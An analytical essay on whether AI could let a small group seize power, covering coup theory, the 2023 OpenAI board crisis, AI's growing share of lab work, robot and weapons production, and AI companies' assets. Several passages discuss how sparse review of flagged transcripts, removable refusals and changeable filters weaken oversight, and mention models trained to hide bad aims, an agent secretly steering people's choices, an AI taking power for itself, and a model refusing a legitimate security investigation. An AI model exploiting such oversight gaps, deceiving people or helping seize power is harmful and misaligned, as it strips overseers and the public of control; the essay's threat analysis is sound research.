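Research on military coups gets closer to an answer. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh analyzed 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. Singh rejects the idea that it resembles a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

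Suppose two commanders must each back either the coup or the government, and both get nothing if they fight each other. One of them prefers the government. He values the outcome at 3 if both back the government and at 1 if both back the coup. If the other commander backs the coup with probability q, his expected payoff is q from joining it and 3(1 − q) from opposing it. He will therefore join a coup he dislikes if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, compares this with Northcote Parkinson's tongue-in-cheek advice to sway votes in parliament by surrounding waverers with people who have made up their minds.

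The theory explains why plotters rush to capture radio stations, and why most coups kill few people. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. The theory also helps explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-ranking officers supported it. The plotters never convinced enough people below them that they were going to win.

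The review also includes cases that fit less well. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but their coup failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the message, but their coup attempt failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Perhaps plotters can broadcast a convincing message only when many officers already want the government gone.

The number of plotters seems to matter less than their positions. In Capozza's model in *When Coups Win* (2026), a group's weight comes from its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the center of power, and extra people add nothing by themselves. Singh likewise found that coups from the lower ranks, which have the most people, failed more often.

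Capozza's model also explains an odd regularity in the data. The online study *coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, almost exactly half. Suppose success would gain the plotters G and failure would cost them L. An attempt is worth making once the chance of success p satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

If plotters stand to gain about as much from success as they would lose from failure, a coup is worth attempting once its chance of success passes one half. Plotters who strike as soon as they pass that threshold will succeed about half the time, however strong the government is. So if AI made coups easier, we might first see more attempts rather than a higher success rate. A low number of attempts today is only mildly reassuring, because it partly reflects how many people a plotter currently has to win over.

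### Replacing people who might refuse

Forethought argues that AI could remove the need to win people over. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Employers have to keep earning human loyalty, whereas an AI workforce could be "singularly loyal", meaning it obeys one person or a small group whatever the institution's rules require. A leader with such a workforce could stage a coup without recruiting anyone, keep the economy going through a general strike, and later replace anyone who had helped.

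AI could begin to replace the people a coup would need without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The AI would then carry out harmful but legal orders that the former employees might have refused. In a similar scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the government with minimal legal checks, and officials who resign in protest leave more positions for AI to fill.

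The argument is strong about the end state, because if machines did all the work and obeyed one person, that person's winning coalition would be close to zero. It is weaker about how anyone gets there, because the insiders would need help from the people they planned to replace until the machine workforce was built. Capozza finds that a junta with a reputation for purging people can become so frightening that nobody wants to join it. A plotter who will soon be able to replace every ally has a similar problem. An engineer or general who understands this has good reason to refuse early, or to demand a share of control that the plotter can't take back. But many people won't think that far ahead, and each step may look like ordinary automation.

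### The OpenAI board and its staff

The best evidence on whether an AI company can do without its staff comes from OpenAI. On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. The directors had clear legal authority. OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the business, and neither investors nor employees could vote the directors out.

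Talks about Altman's return broke down over the weekend, and the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. The signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four.

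The board gave in because it was about to control a company with almost nobody in it. The staff could credibly threaten to leave, since Microsoft had money, data centers and a license to OpenAI's technology. Many also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares and the firing put the sale at risk. The letter solved the coordination problem that Singh describes. Signing was risky for the first few people, but once 500 had signed, joining them was safer than holding out.

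This shows that in 2023 the legal right to run an AI lab gave a board little power without the staff's support. But it is poor evidence that staff would stop an executive from grabbing power, because they sided with the chief executive against the directors whose job was to supervise him. The board had also explained very little, so employees were not weighing their support for Altman against a clear danger to the public.

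In 2018, several thousand Google employees protested a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. So AI staff sometimes act against their employer's wishes on principle. But Google gave up only a contract, and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers.

### How much of the labs' work AI does

Staff could threaten OpenAI in 2023 because no machine could do their jobs, and that has started to change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the ratio had reached 5.7 in OpenAI's November update.

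An agent workday is just eight hours of running time. At 5.7 workdays, each researcher has the equivalent of about two agents running around the clock, and an agent that spends all night on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. The success rates are more informative. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

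Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, separate the work into three parts that companies are giving to AI at different speeds:

| | What AI did by autumn 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | wrote over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | gave directions, corrected agents and approved results |
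| Reviewing agents' work | screened most activity for dangerous behavior | read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flagged each week |
| Making decisions | proposed and designed experiments | set priorities and decided on large training runs and releases |

Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any category of work that Anthropic measured. But companies have a strong incentive to remove the remaining people. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so by Amdahl's law the slow human steps increasingly limit the overall speed. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

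AI agents have so far affected research much less than their number suggests. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

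None of these figures measures how many employees a lab could do without. Pistillo and colleagues point out that ratios of agents to people measure quantity more than quality. When OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous problem about fluid flow, the agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person thousands of years to read. A run like that can multiply the ratio even if the lab still needs every employee.

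OpenAI's staff also seem to think they still matter. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is a large share, but it would leave most of the team in place. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment, but one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

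Averages are also misleading if the remaining human tasks are the important ones. A lab that has automated 99% of its work may still depend on the few people who can restart a failed training run or authorize a release. Those few could stop a plotting executive more easily than ordinary employees could, but the executive would have far fewer people to persuade, promote or dismiss.

Staff could also lose their ability to notice wrongdoing well before they lose their jobs. People at Anthropic read about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. If they chose at random, and a hidden scheme produced 1,000 flagged transcripts, the chance that anyone would read any of them in a week is about 39%. Anthropic's filters are meant to pick out the worst cases, but an executive planning to misuse the model might be able to change the filters.

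### Technicians, soldiers and officials

AI agents on a server can't replace the people who operate physical systems. Technicians at a rented data center work for its owner, so the chief executive of the lab renting it can't automate their jobs. Power stations, payment networks and armies also have their own staff and managers.

Seizing power by force doesn't necessarily take many soldiers. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a coup might take perhaps one to three thousand, while a much larger number choose to stay in their barracks. An AI company has neither group, so its insiders would have to win over officers, as past plotters have, or wait until machines could replace soldiers.

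AI might still help them recruit the officers, by estimating who would join or tailoring a message to each one. But every approach to an officer would risk exposure. Needing fewer people inside the company therefore does little to reduce the number needed outside it.

### Would the AI obey?

If a plotter replaces people with AI, the AI may refuse to help too. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law. It recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their models' instructions. Models can refuse even powerful customers, as the Pentagon complained Claude did. They can also refuse people with legitimate aims, as when commercial models declined to help Hugging Face investigate an attack.

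This check is much weaker against the developer's own leaders. Staff often already have "helpful-only" versions, and whoever controls training can remove a model's refusals or train a new model without them. An executive can also rephrase a request as often as necessary. A general who refuses to join a coup may report it, but when a model refuses on a private server, other people can find out only if somebody reads the logs.

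Copies of one model are also much more alike than people are. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them go along is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If 1,000 identical copies of a model do the work instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model would refuse, the plan has a 99% chance of going ahead. Real copies see different instructions and may behave differently, but replacing people with copies still weakens this protection. The similarity can also hinder a plotter, who can't look for a more corruptible copy if the model reliably refuses.

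Dropping human helpers also means trusting the AI completely. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers deliberately trained to have bad aims. They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. A ruler with only AI advisers could be following the AI's plan without realizing it. Forethought accepts that a coup carried out with a deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

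A cautious plotter who doubted the machines' loyalty would have a strong reason to keep some human colleagues who could check them. But people who attempt coups are willing to risk prison or death, and some will convince themselves that their model is loyal. Doubts about loyalty therefore probably reduce the number of attempts more than they reduce the danger from each one.

### People who have to accept the result

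Someone who seizes buildings, weapons and computers still needs people to accept their rule. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and several thousand rebel troops took over Berlin almost without a fight. Senior civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on Kapp's authority, and a general strike shut down transport and much of the city's power and water. Kapp gave up after four days.

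An AI workforce could have done the civil servants' paperwork. With enough robots, it might also have kept the power stations running, which is why Forethought thinks strikes could become ineffective. But the central bank had enough clerks to pay Kapp and refused because it did not recognize him as the government. Someone who controlled a modern bank's computers could move the money anyway, but the payment would be useful only if sellers, foreign banks and other governments accepted it as valid.

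No amount of computing can produce legitimacy directly, but this objection is weaker than it seems because rulers can often manage with obedience from people who dislike them. Like Singh's officers, citizens may obey simply because they expect everyone else to. AI propaganda and surveillance could strengthen that expectation, particularly if they made it hard for opponents to see how numerous they were, since people who can't find out what others think are much easier to rule. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could see how many colleagues agreed with them by counting the signatures on their letter.

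### How low could the number go?

No dataset covers this, so the ranges in the following table are rough judgments about what it would take to control a large, rich state. They assume the AI obeys the insiders.

| AI available to the insiders | People to run the models | People to operate physical systems | Who has to accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly that of December 2026 | 30 to 300 | thousands to tens of thousands | most officials and soldiers, and most of the public |
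| Able to do all office and research work | 1 to 20 | still thousands | nearly the same, though fewer officials |
| The same, plus loyal machines in most armed and essential services | 1 to 10 | 0 to several hundred | any remaining armed forces, other states, and enough of the public to prevent sabotage |

The first estimate is far below a leading lab's headcount, because running a finished model takes many fewer people than building the next one. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012, and it ran on rented servers. A frontier model is harder to operate, and a group that wanted to stay ahead of rivals for long would also need researchers.

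Most of the people in the table would not need to know the purpose of their work until late in the plan. Keeping servers running for a coup, for example, involves the same work as keeping them running for customers. With today's AI, the plan could therefore involve perhaps a few dozen knowing participants, far fewer than the number of people whose cooperation matters. A handful might already be enough for a lesser aim, such as secret trading.

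The number of people needed to run the models could fall within a few years if the labs' forecasts are right. The number needed outside the labs should fall much more slowly, because it depends on what armies, governments and utilities decide to automate and whose orders they let the machines follow. Lab staff therefore have the most leverage while their employer still needs them. If they want a rule that no single executive can direct the company's agents unsupervised, they would do better to insist on it now than to threaten to resign once the agents can do their work.

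## How quickly could AI produce robots, factories and weapons?

Replacing soldiers, technicians and construction workers would take capable robots, and the world makes very few of them. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. The firm's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If makers ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total for 2026 will be about 55,000.

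Other counts differ a lot, probably because they define a humanoid robot differently. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. Whichever count is right, few of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

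Industrial robots, most of them arms fixed to a factory floor, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and forecasts 655,000 for 2026. China installed 59% of the 2025 total, and the United States about 6%.

Where humanoid robots are made matters because the leading AI labs are American. Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla started a production line for its Optimus robot in California in October 2026 and may deliver to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*), but it has given no output target. An American lab that wanted thousands of humanoids soon would probably have to buy them from China, and either government could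 block the sale.

### Delays that thinking doesn't remove

Physical assets make up much of the "everything else" in the production function, and people usually expect them to be the slowest part. A factory needs a site, permits, a building, specialized machines, a power supply and trained workers, many of which must come in a fixed order. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a Western factory takes six months to plan and two years to build, instant planning cuts the total only from 30 months to 24.

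Recent projects give an idea of the delays:

| | Example or typical case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | TSMC's first Arizona plant, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024 | about 3.5 years |
| Nuclear power plant | two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, started in 2013 and finished in 2023 and 2024 | about 10 years each |
| Gas power plant | large turbines ordered in late 2025 | often 4 years or more for the turbine alone |
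| Large data center | a new site with its own power supply | usually 1 to 3 years |
| Data center in an existing building | the first phase of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, 2024 | 122 days |
| Robot or car factory | China | 6 to 12 months |
| Robot or car factory | most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Converting a car factory | United States | 6 to 10 months |

The figures for robot and car factories come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Its best case is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

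xAI's Colossus data center shows how much delay a rich and impatient company can avoid. xAI moved into a disused appliance factory and ran gas generators on trailers while it waited for enough power from the grid. Environmental groups accused it of running them without the necessary permits. None of this required superhuman intelligence, but it did require a suitable empty building, existing generators and finished chips. No data center can open faster than chip factories can supply it.

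Part shortages can delay production even when the factory is ready. Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a humanoid robot with the world's output of each part. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current output of the scarcest types of reducer would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went into humanoids, roughly nine times the 2026 total. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a huge rise in demand could plausibly increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

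They also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. All these estimates assume ordinary human managers and workers, without superhuman planning or robots that help to build robots.

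### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) argues that AI could make physical production grow far faster than this, in three stages:

1. AI directs human labor. People still do the manual work, but AI plans it and tells them what to do. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots build robots. Automated factories replace manual workers, and the stock of robots and factories copies itself about once a year using today's physical technology.
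3. Microscopic machines build things from the smallest parts up. Forethought thinks they could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The tenfold gain from AI-directed labor has some precedent for single products. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, by Denain and Rivière's figures, which is fast enough for a tenfold increase in a little over two years. But the aircraft makers took workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy. A single company could do the same, but a whole economy can't, so a tenfold rise in total output would have to come from using the same people and machines much better.

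The one-year doubling has a firmer basis in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which reaches a similar figure from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, replaces human labor in these tables with robots and chips, then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

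The principle is easiest to see with one industry. Suppose machinery worth $100 million can produce another $70 million of machinery a year after replacing whatever wears out. If the new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year. If each machine takes L years to install, the annual growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.7 × e^(−gL)

With a one-year construction delay, the growth rate g falls from 0.70 to about 0.45, and doubling takes around 19 months. Binder likewise finds that a fully automated American economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

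Today's economy grows much more slowly largely because extra factories would have no one to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots can do manual work, investing becomes far more attractive. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. No humanoid robot on sale in 2026 could replace a person like this in most jobs.

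These estimates describe an economy that is already automated. Growth is much slower in Binder's simulation of the transition to that economy, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the tools needed to make more. Total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. This delay is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the industrial explosion soon after getting a capability edge.

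The microscopic machines are the most speculative part. Forethought bases its case for them on biology and on how industries improve with experience. Some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so physical replication can be very fast. But bacteria need ready-made nutrients, and nobody knows how to make an artificial version of a bacterium that also builds useful products. Developing one would take a lot of laboratory work before the fast replication could begin.

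### How long a thousandfold increase takes

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2^10 = 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten of them. From a base of 55,000 humanoids a year, that would mean about 55 million a year. The time required depends entirely on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | the robotics federation's forecast for industrial robots, 2026 to 2029 | 100 years |
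| 1 year | Forethought and Binder, for automated industry | 10 years |
| 6 months | humanoid production from 2022 to 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate | 5 years |
| 3 months | chosen for illustration | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | a case discussed by two Forethought researchers | 10 weeks |

The six-month figure is a poor guide because humanoid makers started from almost nothing and sell robots mainly for research and publicity. The weekly figure applies to a late stage of the process. It comes from Davidson and MacAskill's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which also covers natural resource limits.

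Forethought expects doublings to get shorter as production grows. In many industries, the cost of each unit falls by a fairly steady percentage every time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 6.5 years. With a 20% reduction each time, they take about 4.5 years. An AI that learned ten times as much from every robot it built would still have to build a tenth as many robots to reach a given speed.

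Even a fast explosion in output would start slowly. If output doubles every year, it will be only four times its starting level after two years. For humanoid robots, that would be about 220,000 a year, fewer than the number of industrial robots that factories already install every six months.

### Tacit knowledge, data and failed prototypes

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner predicted that self-replicating robot factories could soon cover the Nevada desert. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) replied that a robot workforce would take "decades at best". The essay accepts that AI will soon outsmart people, but argues that intelligence doesn't supply energy, materials or unwritten knowledge.

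Manufacturing depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that isn't written down. TSMC already ran the world's most advanced chip factories in Taiwan, but it delayed its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough workers with the right skills, and it flew in experienced technicians. An AI that had read every manual might face the same problem.

It could get around some of this by hiring those technicians, asking them questions and recording what they do. Robot makers already train AI on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. In Forethought's account, people also keep doing the manual work at first, which gives the AI time to learn from them. So tacit knowledge would probably slow the project at first rather than block it permanently, but skilled workers would have some power over the project until the AI learned what they know.

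Nautilus also points out that AI can't learn the physical properties of objects from video alone. Robots can collect that information by handling things. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would gather 200,000 hours of experience daily, about as much as 100 full-time workers gather in a year. But the makers would need 10,000 robots good enough to attempt the tasks, and some things take just as long to learn with more robots. To learn whether a joint lasts five years, for example, engineers have to wait five years or rely on a shorter, harsher test that may mislead them.

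Failed prototypes cause a similar delay. Suppose a team needs ten versions of a machine before one works reliably, and each takes three months to build and test. Even if AI designed each version instantly, building and testing them would take two and a half years. Better simulations and building several versions at once might cut this to four rounds, which would still take a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, similarly predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

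Making thousands of robots is also much harder than making one good prototype. Tesla showed its first working Optimus in 2022, and Musk hoped to build about 5,000 in 2025, but the company shipped a few hundred at most that year. AgiBot, a Chinese company that had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told reporters that a laboratory prototype, a product fit for mass production and a reliable supply chain are "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). AgiBot benefits from making its achievement sound difficult, but Tesla's delays support the claim.

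Nautilus correctly argues that expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of everything that goes into it, back to the mines. Binder handles this point better, because the government tables include those purchases. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth only a little. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before labor ran short, provided that workers moved to the remaining jobs.

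The tables describe American industry in 2017, run by experienced people with working supply chains. They can show how much steel and electricity an automated factory would need, but not how long it would take to get the factory working without people, and Binder's reply doesn't resolve this weakness. An automated economy might get factories working more easily by choosing simpler, slower methods than today's. For example, it could make chips by drawing circuits with electron beams. The machines for this are far easier to build than the ones in leading chip factories, but they are too slow for commercial mass production.

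Permits are harder to assess because they depend on politics. Nautilus mentions that the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. Binder replies that regulation would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, because a state or country that allowed the factories would get rich and others would follow. That is plausible over decades, but it helps much less if a company needs a factory next year, and moving to a more permissive country would put the factory within reach of that country's police.

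Nautilus also lists predictions that failed, such as Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. These failed because the AI wasn't good enough, so they are weak evidence about how fast good AI could build things. "Decades at best" looks too pessimistic for robot production, given Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2030, but it may be right for an economy that mostly runs without people.

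### Weapons production

Major weapons take even longer than factories. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2025 that major weapons programs still in development would need almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. A private developer might avoid the government reviews that slow programs like the F-35, but it would still have to test the weapon and find a manufacturer.

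Producing more of an existing weapon is faster, but still slow compared with software. The US Army was getting about 14,000 large artillery shells a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and about 40,000 three years later, well short of its target of 100,000. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon agreed to raise production of a Patriot interceptor missile from about 600 a year to 2,000. The agreement allowed seven years for the increase, even though the design, the customer and the money were already in place.

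Drones are the main exception. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and think it could be making 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges. They note that production of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine began in workshops and has passed 2 million a year. AI companies are good at software, and better software could make each drone much more useful.

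A company would need more than drone production to build an army. Governments license military explosives, restrict who may buy them, and monitor military-scale purchases. States also already have weapons accumulated over decades. A private group with 1,000 capable military robots would need ten doublings to reach a million, and its suppliers, neighbors and government would have most of that time to notice.

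Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production is therefore much more relevant to countries than to companies. A country can give its industry a decade to grow and defend it in the meantime, whereas a company can do this only as long as its government allows it.

### Renting an industrial base

A small group may not need its own factories. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, and other companies assemble nearly all of them. A lab with money could also hire manufacturers, order parts from existing suppliers, and use AI to design the product and manage the work. Production might start within months if the product is similar to what a factory already makes. The lab would avoid most construction delays, but the manufacturer would see the designs and could refuse the order.

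Buying a manufacturer gives more control. In the United States, the parties to a purchase worth more than about $130 million usually have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait 30 days. The new owner can then direct the factory if its managers and workers cooperate. Many valuable factories aren't for sale, and the owners of the best ones are often committed to other customers for years.

People are also much easier to get than robots. At $30 an hour, 1,000 full-time workers cost about $60 million a year, and a lab could begin hiring immediately. An AI could tell each worker what to do, as in Forethought's AI-directed labor, but within a single company. For the next few years, this is probably the fastest way for a lab to turn a capability edge into physical output. But any of the workers could ask what they are making, refuse to make it or call a journalist.

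Secrecy makes most of this much harder. The entries below are rough judgments about a lab with plenty of money and AI somewhat better than that of December 2026.

| | A company acting openly | A few insiders hiding their purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | thousands within a year, if makers agree to sell | small numbers, which could do little useful work |
| Work by outside factories | within months | difficult for anything unusual, because the manufacturer sees the designs |
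| A large new factory | six months to several years | almost impossible, with about 2,000 builders on the site |
| Weapons in large numbers | years, under government contracts and licenses | very unlikely to stay hidden from suppliers and officials |

Insiders would probably have their best chance of controlling many machines by taking over military robots that a government had already bought. Most of Forethought's routes to a coup require such robots. If the robots ran on the lab's AI, the lab would not need a factory, and the doubling times would hardly matter. Officials can guard against this when they sign the contract by deciding who may change the robots' software and ensuring that no supplier can do it alone.

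## What do the leading AI companies already own?

By late 2026, none of the five leading American AI developers had to rent, hire or buy everything except its model. OpenAI was roughly in that position in 2022, and the skeptical case is easiest to make about such a lab. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, have huge businesses outside AI. OpenAI and Anthropic started with little besides staff and rented chips, and have since gained money and customers much faster than physical assets.

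| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or recent funding | $127 billion (December 2025) | $82 billion (December 2025) | $20 billion raised by xAI before SpaceX bought it (January 2026) | $122 billion raised (March 2026) | $131.7 billion (June 2026), plus about $117 billion from its stock market listing (November 2026) |
| Revenue | $127.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $201 billion (2025) | $14.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $13 billion (2025) | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
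| Users or customers | 1 billion for the Gemini app (October 2026) | 3.6 billion people a day (December 2025) | about 600 million a month on X and Grok (January 2026), over 9 million Starlink customers (December 2025) | 900 million a week (February 2026) | more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year (September 2026) |
| US government work | part of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion (2022), up to $200 million for military AI (2025) | approval for agencies to use its Llama models (2025) | $5.9 billion for 28 national security launches (2025), up to $200 million for military AI (2025) | up to $200 million for military AI (2025) | up to $200 million for military AI (2025), before the Pentagon's ban (2026) |
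| Physical assets | about 5 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025), about 2,500 robotaxis (November 2025) | about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | over 9,000 satellites (end of 2025), rockets, its own data centers | few, mostly rents | few, $482 million spent on property and equipment (first half of 2026) |
| Federal lobbying in 2024 | about $15 million | $24 million | about $3 million | $1.8 million | $0.7 million |
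| Other political money | $1 million for President Trump's inauguration (2025) | $65 million planned for state elections (2026) | about $290 million from Elon Musk personally (2024 elections) | $25 million from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a pro-Trump group (2025) | $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation (2026) |

The figures are from different dates, which matters for companies growing this fast, and a company may not hold all the money it has raised. But the differences between the companies are much larger than these errors. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's third-quarter operating profit at $40.6 billion, more than twice Anthropic's entire revenue.

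Much of Alphabet's money is already being spent or committed, though. The company was investing $51 billion a quarter, which pushed its free cash flow below zero, according to marktEINBLICKE's *Alphabet* (2026), a German market report. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some due after 2031.

*SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's revenue more than doubled in a year and that AI overtook its Starlink satellite internet service in revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes $7.6 billion in AI revenue to computing leases, the Grok chatbot and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought. An unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. If that customer is Anthropic, it paid SpaceX about $5 billion that quarter. About two-thirds of SpaceX's AI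 revenue would then be rent from a competitor, which is little evidence of demand for SpaceX's own models.

Political spending is small compared with these sums. The five companies together spent about $45 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Musk personally spent more than six times that on the year's elections. An insider's private fortune can therefore matter more in politics than the company's budget. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the closing price on 20 November, each stake was worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

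### How much money Anthropic has

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion. At the end of June, it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026). Most of this money came from financing in the previous six months, which had brought in $110.8 billion.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity by 30 September, including a credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It then announced gross proceeds of $119.5 billion from its November listing and a private share sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). It expects to keep about $117 billion of this (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But $12.5 billion of the proceeds came from Google and AMD, which had already promised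 the money on certain conditions. Their purchases reduced what Anthropic can draw from them later by the same amount.

The proceeds and September's liquidity total about $264 billion, before whatever Anthropic has spent since. About $70.7 billion of its commitments come due in the year after September, so it could pay that much annually for more than three years with no income. The bills will grow, because its total commitments are around $900 billion. Until the middle of 2026, revenue was growing faster than the cost of compute. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. By Nolan's figures, however, revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter while operating expenses rose about 65%, though $2 billion of those expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

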